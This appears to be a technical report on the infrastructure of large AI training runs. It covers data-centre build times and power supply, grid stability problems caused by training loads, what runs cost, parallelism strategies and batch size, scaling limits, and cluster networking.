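Colossus is the fastest large build so far. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that construction took 122 days, after others had told the company to expect 24 months. The first phase had about 100,000 H100s, and xAI doubled the cluster in another 92 days. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster needs around 300 MW, slightly less than the 340 MW that the multipliers above give for 200,000 H100s.

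xAI saved time on both the building and the power supply. It put the chips in a former Electrolux factory with 750,000 square feet of floor space, as an investor report by BOND notes, so it didn't have to construct a building from nothing. It also brought in mobile gas turbines, which appear to have supplied most of the electricity while xAI trained Grok 4. This let xAI start before the grid could provide full power, but the turbines brought legal trouble. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over claims that they pollute Black neighbourhoods, according to the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, in *Where are all the data centers*.

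The 122 days can't be compared directly with the lead times in the table, because xAI counts from groundbreaking, which excludes any time it spent finding the factory and ordering chips. Its timeline also shows 276 days from groundbreaking to the full 200,000 chips, two months longer than the two phases combined.

OpenAI's partners used on-site power at a larger scale at Stargate Abilene in Texas, with mixed results. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024. The large turbines that normally power the grid also had waiting lists of up to seven years. Crusoe, Abilene's developer, therefore ordered 29 smaller turbines derived from jet engines, with a combined capacity of more than 1,000 MW. It planned to run the site on gas first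 and draw more from the grid later.

Crusoe started the first two buildings in September 2024 and had them running 12 months later. But that winter, faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time. Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were still not running in June.

Amazon started building a grid-powered site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time. Cleanview's analysis of satellite images indicates that the site passed 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much capacity. Whether the grid is faster depends on the location. Amazon could get a large grid supply at New Carlisle, but a developer in Northern Virginia might wait years for one.

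Abilene was expensive too. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, whereas a typical data centre costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt without chips. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant that can run a 1 GW site, which would explain less than half of the difference. The rest may reflect the unusual equipment and the rush to build. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $32 billion for the whole of Abilene, chips included, now looks too low, since chips and other computing equipment are normally the largest expense.

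A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for individual sites, including projections for those still under construction. Epoch AI uses permits, company statements and satellite images to measure the time from the first visible work on the land until the site's total power capacity reaches 1 GW. This excludes planning, fundraising and any wait for a grid connection before work on the land starts.

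Colossus 2, also in Memphis, is the largest known data centre by computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 90 times as many as the example run uses. If all of them worked on one job as efficiently as in the example run, they could complete a run a hundred times larger in about 68 days, without dividing the training between sites.

### Why a site's power draw swings

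Because training is synchronous, all the chips pause together to exchange results. An H100's power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds during such a pause, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for racks. For the chips alone, that is a swing of about 9 MW with 16,384 H100s and 56 MW with 100,000. The real swing is smaller when chips can calculate while they communicate, but most training jobs still include some waiting at the end of each step.

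A power grid must balance supply and demand from moment to moment. Generators can take 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden jump in demand, according to Nvidia, so they cannot follow changes that happen every second or so. Utilities therefore limit how fast a large customer may raise or lower its consumption and how much that consumption may fluctuate.

The frequency of the power swings matters as well as their size. Lines and generators have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of them can build up strong oscillations. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) analysed power readings from a large training job at Microsoft and found that most of the variation occurred between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Long transmission lines have natural frequencies below once a second, and neighbouring generators can oscillate against each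 other at roughly 1 to 2.5 times a second. Large turbine shafts respond at about 7 times a second and above, and sustained resonance there could crack them.

So far there is more evidence of oscillations than of damage. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations of about 200 MW, which stopped only when operators took the plant out of service. They caused no serious disruption, but a very large training job could produce bigger ones. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that grid monitoring has linked AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second. *EasyRider* reports that some new data centres have failed to get approval because of the instability that training can cause.

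One remedy is to give the chips pointless calculations during the pauses so that their power draw stays high. Choukse and colleagues built software that does this. It slowed training by less than 5% but used a considerable share of the servers' ordinary processors. Ardestani and colleagues report a slowdown below 3% for Meta's version, which removed the training pulses across a region-scale cluster. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) treats such software as a supplement to other measures because it is generally too slow to deal with the sudden imbalance that a grid fault causes.

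Nvidia built a similar function into the GB200. Operators can limit how quickly a chip's power rises or falls and set a minimum power level while a job is running. In a simulation based on readings from Microsoft's job, a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. The chip can still briefly exceed its rating by 10%, so its power can vary by a fifth of the rated value. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to fluctuate by only 10 MW, this hardware alone could not meet the limit.

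Energy storage avoids most of the waste because it charges during the pauses and discharges when the chips start calculating again. Choukse and colleagues recommend putting it in each rack, so that the equipment between the rack and the grid also sees a steady load. In *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System*, Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues (2026) combine batteries for slower changes with supercapacitors for fast ones. Supercapacitors can charge and discharge very often with little wear (*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers*, 2026).

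Energy storage large enough to cover the start or end of a training job would be very expensive, however, and jobs rarely start or stop. Choukse and colleagues therefore propose using the chips' own controls to handle starting and stopping, and storage in the racks to absorb the power swings at each step.

### What a run costs

A developer can rent the 16,384 chips or buy them. Epoch AI puts a typical price for an H100-hour at about $2, so the 24 million chip-hours in the example run would cost about $49 million. Buying the chips would cost around $570 million, but the developer would own them afterwards.

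Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charge a run only for the value that its hardware loses while the run is using it. They assume that hardware loses value as quickly as newer chips improve, which gives approximately

cost = value of the cluster × (days ÷ 365) × 0.32

For the example run, that comes to $31 million plus a few million for electricity. In Cottier and colleagues' data, estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high on average, but large developers often pay less than the public price.

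| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | About $2 million | $40 million | $490 million |
| Hardware use over the model's whole development | $4 million | $90 million | No estimate |
| Buying the cluster | Value not stated | $800 million | $7 billion to $10 billion |

The GPT-3 figure for the final run is the $4 million below it divided by 2.2, Cottier and colleagues' median ratio of total development compute to final-run compute. They plot the cost of buying GPT-3's cluster on a chart but do not state the value in their text. The purchase cost under Grok 4 is for the whole of Colossus, and Epoch AI has published estimates at both ends of the range. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the cost of hardware use over development rose about 22-fold while training compute rose about 70-fold, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar.

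All these figures are rough. Cottier and colleagues consider their estimates for final runs on GPUs accurate to within a factor of three or four. Epoch AI got $490 million for Grok 4 from both rental prices and depreciation, but both calculations rely on the same uncertain estimate of chip-hours. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* says this is nine times the cost of training Llama 3, which would then be about $54 million, close to the estimate for the example run.

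Estimates of how fast training costs are growing range from about 2 to 3.5 times a year. Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. In November 2026 Epoch AI put it at 3.5 times a year, which fits its estimates that training compute for leading language models grows 5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to show that the cost of the most expensive known run rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or twofold a year.

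The lower figure may miss some expensive models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. At Epoch AI's rates, a hundred times the compute costs about 36 times as much.

In Cottier and colleagues' breakdown of the hardware and energy costs of a training run, chips make up 44% on average, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between them 17% and energy 9%. Staff costs are separate from these, and researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49% of the total cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, including their shares in the company.

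Research computing can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give a cost of about $390 million, a small part of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research and development computing in 2024. The gap is much wider than Cottier and colleagues' ratio of 2.2, probably because their ratio covers work on a single model, while OpenAI's budget covered all of its research. If the example run made up a tenth of its developer's research computing, roughly final runs' share at OpenAI that year, the whole budget would be about $490 million, not far below the price of the cluster.

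## Dividing the training across tens of thousands of chips

The developer has to divide a single calculation among 16,384 chips. About a hundred H100s could hold the example model and its training state, but they would need 27 years to train it. Adding chips shortens the run only if each one keeps calculating, and every way of dividing the work makes chips wait for data from other chips. How the developer divides the work therefore greatly affects MFU.

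A language model is a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying large matrices of parameters by activations, the intermediate numbers that represent the text at that point in the model. At each training step the chips process a batch, usually millions of tokens, in smaller portions called microbatches, and then update the parameters once. A developer can split the batch, the matrices, the stack of layers, the individual passages of text or the experts. Each kind of split is a form of parallelism, and large runs combine several. The table is adapted from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's training software.

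| Form of parallelism | What the developer divides | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The examples in a batch | Gradients | Once per step |
| Fully sharded data | The examples and all stored training state | Parameters and gradients | Every layer, every microbatch |
| Tensor | Individual matrices | Partial results | Several times per layer, every microbatch |
| Pipeline | The stack of layers | Activations and their gradients | At each boundary between stages, every microbatch |
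| Context | Long passages | Attention data | Every attention layer, every microbatch |
| Expert | The experts | Activations of selected tokens | Every mixture-of-experts layer, every microbatch |

### Data parallelism

A replica is a group of chips that together hold one full copy of the model. In data parallelism, every replica works on different examples. In each step, the replicas average their gradients and make the same update, so the copies stay identical. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that with R replicas and N parameters, each replica has to receive 2N(R − 1)/R numbers per step. That is less than two numbers per parameter, however many replicas there are. Chips can also start exchanging some gradients while they are still calculating others, so data parallelism works over relatively slow links. Its main limit is the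 batch size, the number of examples used in each step, because every replica needs examples to work on.

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because each replica stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. Developers can save most of this memory by sharding, or giving each replica only a part to store. Twelve of the 16 bytes hold the 32-bit copy and the running averages, which the chips need only for the update. Each replica can update its own share of the parameters and then send the new values to the others, which adds almost no traffic.

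Fully sharded data parallelism also splits the parameters and gradients. Just before using a layer, the chips gather its parameters from one another, and they discard the copies afterwards. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, puts this traffic at 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism. The chips may also have to repeat it for every microbatch.

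Mixture-of-experts models make the gathering less worthwhile, because the chips have to move all the parameters but each token uses only a few. When Tao and colleagues added experts to a model without increasing the arithmetic per token, training slowed down, so they switched to keeping the parameters in place and sharding only the data needed for the update. Fan's team at Nvidia kept the gathering but scheduled it separately for each matrix multiplication, so that each multiplication waits only for its own parameters while other transfers continue in the background. How much of the gathering can overlap with computation depends mainly on how many tokens each expert processes at a time, since more tokens mean more arithmetic for the same transfer.

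### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across chips. Each chip multiplies the activations by its slice of a matrix, and the chips then add up their partial results. They do this for the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, in the forward and backward passes. The next calculation depends on the sum, so the chips can do little else while they wait for it. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a server or rack, where the links are fastest.

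A chip also works less efficiently on smaller slices. An H100 can do about 299 multiplications and additions on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that it needs square matrices of about 900 rows and columns to stay busy. With smaller ones, it spends part of its time waiting for memory.

### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. The first stage processes a microbatch and passes the activations to the second, which works on them while the first starts on the next microbatch. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Little data crosses each boundary, so stages can be in different servers.

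The main cost is idle time. At the start of a step, later stages have nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches them, and towards the end the stages run out of work one after another. With P equal stages and M microbatches, the share of time that chips are idle is

idle share = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + M)

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the chips are idle 48% of the time (15/31). With 64 microbatches, this falls to 19%. MFU differed by up to 3.1-fold between the layouts Sarkar and colleagues tested, and they found that the ratio of microbatches to stages explained almost all of the differences. They recommend at least four microbatches per stage.

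If the batch is too small for that, a developer can give each group of chips V short blocks of layers from different parts of the model instead of one long block. Each microbatch then passes through the chips V times, and V × M replaces M in the formula. With 16 stages, 16 microbatches and V = 8, the idle share is 15/143, or 10.5%, but the chips exchange activations V times as often. Another method postpones some of the gradient calculations to fill the gaps. It can remove the idle time completely if there are at least 2P − 1 microbatches, but it needs about twice as much memory.

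The formula also assumes that every stage takes the same time, which is hard to arrange when layers differ. In one of Nvidia's tests, with 4 stages, 16 microbatches and V = 4, the ideal idle share was 4.5%, but the last stage had 20% more computation than the average, and the first stage spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting.

### Context parallelism

The activations for a very long passage can take up more memory than a chip has. Context parallelism, sometimes called sequence parallelism, gives each chip a slice of the passage. Most of a layer's calculations treat each token separately, so they need no extra communication. But in attention each token draws on earlier ones, so the chips exchange keys and values, the numbers that attention uses to relate tokens to each other.

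Computing attention for a token involves all the tokens before it, so giving each chip one equal slice of a passage would leave the chips with later slices more work. Meta instead cut each passage into twice as many chunks as there were chips and gave each chip an early chunk and a late one. Exchanging data between the chips took little time compared with computing attention, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the passage length, while the amount of data exchanged grows only in proportion to the length.

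Fan and colleagues spread each million-token passage over 128 chips in two racks and found that almost none of the data exchange between chips overlapped with calculation. Each chip did 30% less useful arithmetic than with 8,192-token passages. Part of the drop came from attention, which used slower 16-bit arithmetic and grew from 3% to 64% of the chips' activity.

### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism puts whole experts on different chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token's activations are sent to the chips that hold its selected experts, and those chips send back the results. The backward pass needs the same two exchanges. Each token goes to only a few experts, so the traffic per chip stays limited even in a large group, which makes larger groups practical than tensor parallelism allows.

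The speed of the links between chips still matters, because the experts cannot start until their tokens arrive. In Sarkar and colleagues' tests, expert parallelism helped within an eight-chip server but hurt when it extended across servers. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips with fast links, and Fan's team used 64 of those chips as one expert group.

Uneven routing is another limit. If too many tokens go to one expert, the chips holding the others have to wait. Developers often add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but in one training run, Tao and colleagues saw the penalty fall while the actual imbalance grew, a failure they call "Token Gerrymandering".

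### Meta's layout for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta combined four of these methods to train Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with no experts to divide. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives three layouts, and in each the number of chips is the product of the four degrees of parallelism.

| | First layout | Second layout | Long passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 8,192 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Tokens per passage | 8,192 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
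| Tensor parallelism | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Context parallelism | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Pipeline parallelism | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Data parallelism | 64 | 128 | 8 |
| Passages per replica per step | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| TeraFLOP/s per chip | 430 | 400 | 380 |
| MFU | 43% | 41% | 38% |

A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. Every layout used the same batch of about 17 million tokens. In the second layout, a step took about 6 seconds, and each replica occupied 128 chips, or 16 servers.

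Meta placed tensor parallelism on the fastest links, inside each server, followed by context, pipeline and data parallelism. A rough calculation from the model's dimensions shows why. In the second layout, each chip had to receive about 240 gigabytes per step for tensor parallelism, 19 for data parallelism and perhaps 9 for pipeline parallelism. The network between servers carried 50 gigabytes per second per chip. At that speed, the tensor traffic would have taken almost 5 seconds, and the chips would have spent most of that time waiting. The data-parallel traffic would have taken about 0.4 seconds, and much of it could happen in the background.

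The pipeline formula also accounts for the drop in MFU from 43% to 41%. Meta's description implies that each group of chips held eight separate one-layer blocks, so V was 8. If a microbatch was one passage, the idle share was 5.5% with 32 passages per replica and 10.5% with 16. That difference alone would lower MFU from 43% to about 41%. Meta likewise attributed the drop to having fewer passages per replica.

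### Results since Llama 3.1

An MFU of about 40% was respectable for the time, but higher was possible. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had reported about 55% on 12,288 GPUs with its MegaScale training system.

More recent results are for faster chips and mostly for mixture-of-experts models. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues reported 1,060 teraFLOP/s per chip on 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300s. The model had 2 trillion parameters, 130 billion of them active. Together the chips did 1.3e19 useful operations per second. At that rate, they would complete the worked example's 3.14e25 FLOP in 28 days if they ran without stopping.

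Fan's team used expert and sharded data parallelism, without tensor or pipeline parallelism. In a separate comparison on 256 to 1,024 chips, this approach was 27 to 31% faster than a tuned layout with a pipeline, but used 29 to 48% more memory. The speed advantage shrank from 26% to 16% when the researchers increased the batch size eightfold, because a pipeline has less idle time with more microbatches.

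| Model | Chips | Main number format | TeraFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 400 | 41% |
| Tao and colleagues' largest benchmark model | 512 B300s | 8-bit | 858 | 38% |
| Fan and colleagues' model | 12,288 GB300s | 8-bit | 1,060 | about 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3, in Nvidia's test | 256 GB300s | 8-bit | 1,648 | about 73% |

The shares for the two GB300 results use the 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s that Tao and colleagues give for the closely related B300. These shares are inflated because the chips did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit formats, for which the peak is about twice as high. Against that peak, the shares would be about 24% and 37%. The DeepSeek-V3 figure also comes from a much smaller cluster, although Nvidia reports that the speed per chip was still 98.5% as high at 1,024 chips.

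Fan and colleagues also report a scaling efficiency of 98.2% between 4,096 and 12,288 chips. Scaling efficiency is the speed per chip in a large cluster divided by the speed per chip in a smaller one, while MFU is the speed per chip divided by its theoretical peak. If chips wait for memory three quarters of the time in both clusters, scaling efficiency can be 100% while MFU is at most 25%. Fan's team added more replicas but kept the groups for parameter sharding and expert parallelism the same size, so any inefficiency inside the groups was already present at 4,096 chips.

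The 98.2% comes from a test in which the batch grew along with the cluster. With the batch fixed, doubling the chips from 6,144 to 12,288 gave an efficiency of 91.7%. That figure is closer to what a developer would get by adding chips to finish the same run sooner.

### The best model per operation and per hour

According to Sarkar and colleagues' scaling law alone, the sparsest mixture of experts makes the best use of a given amount of compute. Their August 2026 paper also uses a hardware model to predict how much chip time each design would take. On 512 chips, the predicted time per useful operation was 1.7 times as long for the sparsest design in their range as for the least sparse one. Splitting the experts into smaller pieces also lowered the predicted loss, but it raised the time per operation by a factor of up to 2.66.

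Maximizing MFU is also the wrong goal, because it can lead to a higher loss. For a cluster of 256 chips available for 20 days, the design with the lowest predicted loss had an MFU of only 12.4% and would complete 1.23e23 FLOP. Another design could complete 1.94e23 FLOP in the same time but would end with a higher loss.

The researchers then trained four models on real hardware, and the hardware model had ranked their speeds correctly. At equal FLOP, a model with 5.6 billion active parameters had a lower loss than one with 8.5 billion for most of the run. The larger model had about 1.2 times the MFU, and it moved ahead much earlier when the two were compared by chip time. Their loss curves were close together by the end, so this is only modest evidence that the ranking reverses, though the differences in speed are much clearer.

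### Critical batch size

Batch size limits how many chips a developer can use through data parallelism. The gradient from a batch estimates the gradient over all possible text, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is accurate enough, more examples barely improve the update. This begins to happen at roughly the critical batch size.

A theory published by McCandlish and colleagues in 2018, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, gives the fall in loss from one step as

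ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

B is the batch size, ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and B_noise is the critical batch size. At B = B_noise, a step achieves half the maximum improvement. Doubling the batch raises this to two thirds, so twice as much text gives only a third more progress per step. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) notes that training with the largest batch the hardware can handle may therefore be wasteful.

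*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the critical size directly. The researchers took saved versions of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, grew quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that grew during the run. It took 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly lower loss.

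McCandlish's theory also provides a way to estimate the critical batch size with less compute, from how much the gradients of individual examples vary. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, these estimates were too low by several orders of magnitude. The method assumes a simpler training algorithm than developers normally use for language models.

For whole training runs, the critical batch size appears to depend mainly on the amount of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) cites a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to experiments, which puts the critical batch size for a run of D tokens at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. For Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives about 36 million, roughly twice the batch Meta used. Fan and colleagues' largest test used about 100 million tokens per step, which by the formula would be efficient only in a run of about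 135 trillion tokens or more. These figures are approximate because frontier runs are far larger than the experiments behind the formula.

Meta's second layout, which had 128 replicas with 16 passages each, shows how a fixed batch limits the number of useful chips. If Meta had used 2,048 replicas, or 262,144 chips, and kept the batch and the rest of the layout the same, each replica would have had only one passage per step. The pipeline's idle share would have risen from 10.5% to 65%, so training would have been only about 6 times as fast with 16 times the chips. A different layout could reduce the idle time, but a fixed batch would still leave less work for each chip.

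Larger runs allow larger batches, though not in proportion to their compute. Under Chinchilla's ratio, a run with a hundred times the compute trains on ten times the text, which by Zhang's formula raises the critical batch size about threefold. The run therefore needs about 3.4 times as many sequential steps. To finish in the same number of days, each step has to be 3.4 times as fast, even though it involves about 30 times as much arithmetic.

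### The limit from data movement and latency

In a paper written at Epoch AI, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled three-month training runs on servers of eight H100s. They concluded that efficiency starts to fall substantially at about 2e28 FLOP for dense models and 7e28 FLOP for mixtures of experts. They count the fall as substantial once MFU drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

The first obstacle is bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data. Each chip multiplies a piece of a matrix by the activations for some tokens. This work can be pictured as a box whose sides are the piece's rows, its columns and the number of tokens. The arithmetic grows with the box's volume, and the data to exchange grows with its surface area. Halving all three sides leaves an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. As more chips share each step, the boxes shrink until moving the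 data takes longer than the arithmetic. Dividing the work along several dimensions at once delays this point because it keeps the boxes closer to cubes, which have the least surface for their volume.

Latency, the minimum delay before an operation can finish, sets a harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, however small the pieces are. In their simplified model, each of 100 layers needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two rounds in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 100 × 4 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. Three months allows about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, that is about 9,000 trillion tokens, enough for 440 trillion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio. The formula C = 6ND then gives about 2e31 FLOP. More chips could not make the run larger, because every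 step would already be as short as possible.

The table shows how the efficiency limit for dense models moves under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Efficient up to (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with today's type of network | 2e28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1e29 |
| Links as fast as those inside a server between all chips | 4e29 |
| Faster links and shorter delays together | 5e31 |
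| Current hardware, with much faster growth in batch size | 3e33 |

Newer chips do not necessarily raise the limit. The modeled limit is slightly higher for the older A100, at 3e28 FLOP, because arithmetic speed roughly tripled from the A100 to the H100 while network bandwidth only doubled. Nvidia's 72-chip racks are a partial step towards fast links between all chips.

Batch size has the largest effect and is the most uncertain assumption. In the simplified model, the limit is proportional to the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of compute. The last row of the table uses the Chinese company DeepSeek's finding that it grows with roughly the cube root, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Zhang's formula combined with Chinchilla's ratio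 gives an exponent of about 0.24, between the two.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also suggests that the limit of 2e28 is too low. It had 126 layers and a batch of about 17 million tokens, whereas the simplified model uses 100 layers and 4 million tokens. Putting Meta's values into the simplified model raises the limit about elevenfold, to around 2e29. The limit also grows with the square of the training time, so training for 8.6 months instead of three would raise it about eightfold.

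Other assumptions make the estimate too high. The estimate leaves out hardware failures and assumes that tokens spread evenly among experts. It also uses Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who trains a smaller model on more text needs more training steps and has smaller matrices to divide among chips.

A run a hundred times larger than the worked example would use 3.14e27 FLOP, about a sixth of the lowest of these limits for H100s. Another hundredfold increase, to about 3e29 FLOP, would be 16 times the main estimate. To train efficiently at that size, developers would need larger batches, shallower models, longer training or better links between chips.

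## Designing the network within and between sites

A training cluster has two kinds of links. Within a scale-up domain, usually one server or one rack, very fast links join a small group of chips. The slower scale-out network joins thousands of these groups. Together, the two kinds of links determine how finely a developer can divide a run before the chips spend too much time waiting for data.

### Fast links within a rack, slower links between racks

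The scale-up domain has 8 chips in an H100 server and 72 in a GB200 or GB300 rack. The bandwidth figures below are for one direction. Nvidia's advertised figures for links within the domain are twice as high because Nvidia adds both directions.

| | H100 server | GB200 or GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the scale-up domain | 8 | 72 |
| Bandwidth per chip inside the domain | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
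| Bandwidth per chip on the scale-out network | 50 GB/s | up to 100 GB/s |

Tensor parallelism belongs on the fast links inside a server. In Meta's Llama 3.1 layout, each chip received 240 gigabytes per step for tensor parallelism. Moving that data takes about half a second over those links, but would take almost 5 seconds over the scale-out network.

Gherghescu, Dumitru and colleagues (2024), in *A Look Into Training Large Language Models on Next Generation Datacenters*, made a similar calculation for an imaginary model with 100 trillion parameters on 72-chip racks. Computing one layer takes 145 milliseconds in the forward pass, and tensor parallelism adds 1.2 milliseconds over the rack's links. Over the scale-out network, which they treat as 18 times slower, it would add 22 milliseconds, during which the chips could do nothing else. They used the two-way bandwidth of the rack's links, so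 the 1.2 milliseconds should probably be about 2.4, which is still small compared with the computing time.

Gradients can travel over the scale-out network, though it helps to combine them first. In this design, each rack holds seven copies of the same layer, one from each of seven replicas of the model. The copies add up their gradients inside the rack, and each then sends only a seventh of the total to other racks. This takes about 60 milliseconds, well within the 290 milliseconds of a layer's backward pass. If every copy sent all its gradients separately, the exchange would take more than 400 milliseconds, and the chips would have to wait.

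### Switch layers and oversubscription

No single switch has enough ports for thousands of chips, so engineers arrange switches in layers. In a Clos network, each switch connects to several switches in the layer above, so data can take many paths between any two distant chips.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the three-layer Ethernet network Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Each rack had 16 H100s and one switch. A second layer of switches joined 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 chips, and a third layer joined eight pods into a cluster of 24,576.

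Meta's network had full bisection bandwidth within each pod, so the chips in any half of a pod could all send to the other half at full speed at the same time. Between pods, the network was oversubscribed 1:7, so the links leaving a pod could carry only a seventh of what its chips could send. Oversubscription reduces the number of switches and cables needed, but it works only if most traffic stays within a pod.

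The worked example's 16,384 chips would occupy six of these pods. If every chip sent data to another pod at once, each would get about 7 gigabytes per second instead of 50. At that rate, the 19 gigabytes that each chip received per step for data parallelism in Meta's layout would take 2.7 seconds to transfer. Much of that time could overlap with computation. The 128 chips of each replica fit inside a pod, so the heavier traffic between them doesn't have to cross the oversubscribed links.

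### InfiniBand or Ethernet

Developers building the scale-out network usually choose between InfiniBand, developed for supercomputers, and Ethernet, the standard in data centres. Both can provide remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a chip read and write the memory of a chip in another server without going through the servers' main processors. The Ethernet version is called RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE).

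Meta found it hard to choose between RoCE and InfiniBand, so it built a 24,000-chip cluster with each. It had four years of experience with RoCE, but its largest RoCE cluster had only 4,000 chips. Its InfiniBand clusters had reached 16,000, but these were research machines, poorly integrated with the company's production systems and designed for older chips. Meta designed the new RoCE cluster to be built quickly and the new InfiniBand cluster to have full bisection bandwidth, and it wanted to learn from running both.

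Meta reported that, after tuning, the two clusters performed equally well on large language models. It trained Llama 3 models on both and used the RoCE cluster for the largest one. Meta published no measurements with this statement, and the clusters differed in layout as well as technology, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the largest model's training run shows that an oversubscribed Ethernet network was good enough for 3.8e25 FLOP.

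This required software changes. Meta matched each form of parallelism to a layer of the network and replaced some of the standard patterns for exchanging data with ones less sensitive to delay. It also had to spread traffic better. Ordinary Ethernet balancing assigns each flow to one path by a fixed formula and is designed for many small, unrelated flows. Training produces a few very large flows that all start together, so two of them can end up on the same link while other links sit idle.

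*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* (2026), which draws on Meta's published account, reports that throughput rose by 40% when Meta split each connection into several flows. Packet loss consistently slowed training, even when fewer than one packet in a million was lost, because RDMA resent the whole message after any loss.

An Ethernet switch can prevent such losses by signalling the sender to pause when the switch's buffers are nearly full. But a pause stops all traffic of the same class on that link, including traffic that isn't causing the congestion, and the blockage can spread backwards through the network. A gentler method is to mark packets when a queue starts to build, so that senders slow down earlier. IBM configured its Vela cluster this way, as *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes.

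Better congestion control doesn't necessarily make training faster. In *Impact of RoCE Congestion Control Policies on Distributed Training of DNNs* (2022), researchers at Meta and the University of Texas compared four congestion control schemes with pausing traffic alone and found little effect on total training time. They concluded that training needed a scheme designed for it.

Newer systems spread traffic more finely. Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet chooses a path for each packet according to how busy the links are, and the receiving network card handles packets that arrive out of order. Spectrum-X also slows senders when many of them target the same chip, which happens when a mixture-of-experts model sends many tokens to one popular expert. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes Multipath Reliable Connection, a protocol that OpenAI developed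 with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia and released in May 2026. The protocol sends the packets of each transfer over hundreds of paths at once and can route around broken links, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI built a networking protocol with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft, and NVIDIA*.

Ethernet has become a serious option for the largest clusters. Nvidia, which sells both InfiniBand and Ethernet, lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle among the users of Spectrum-X, its Ethernet platform.

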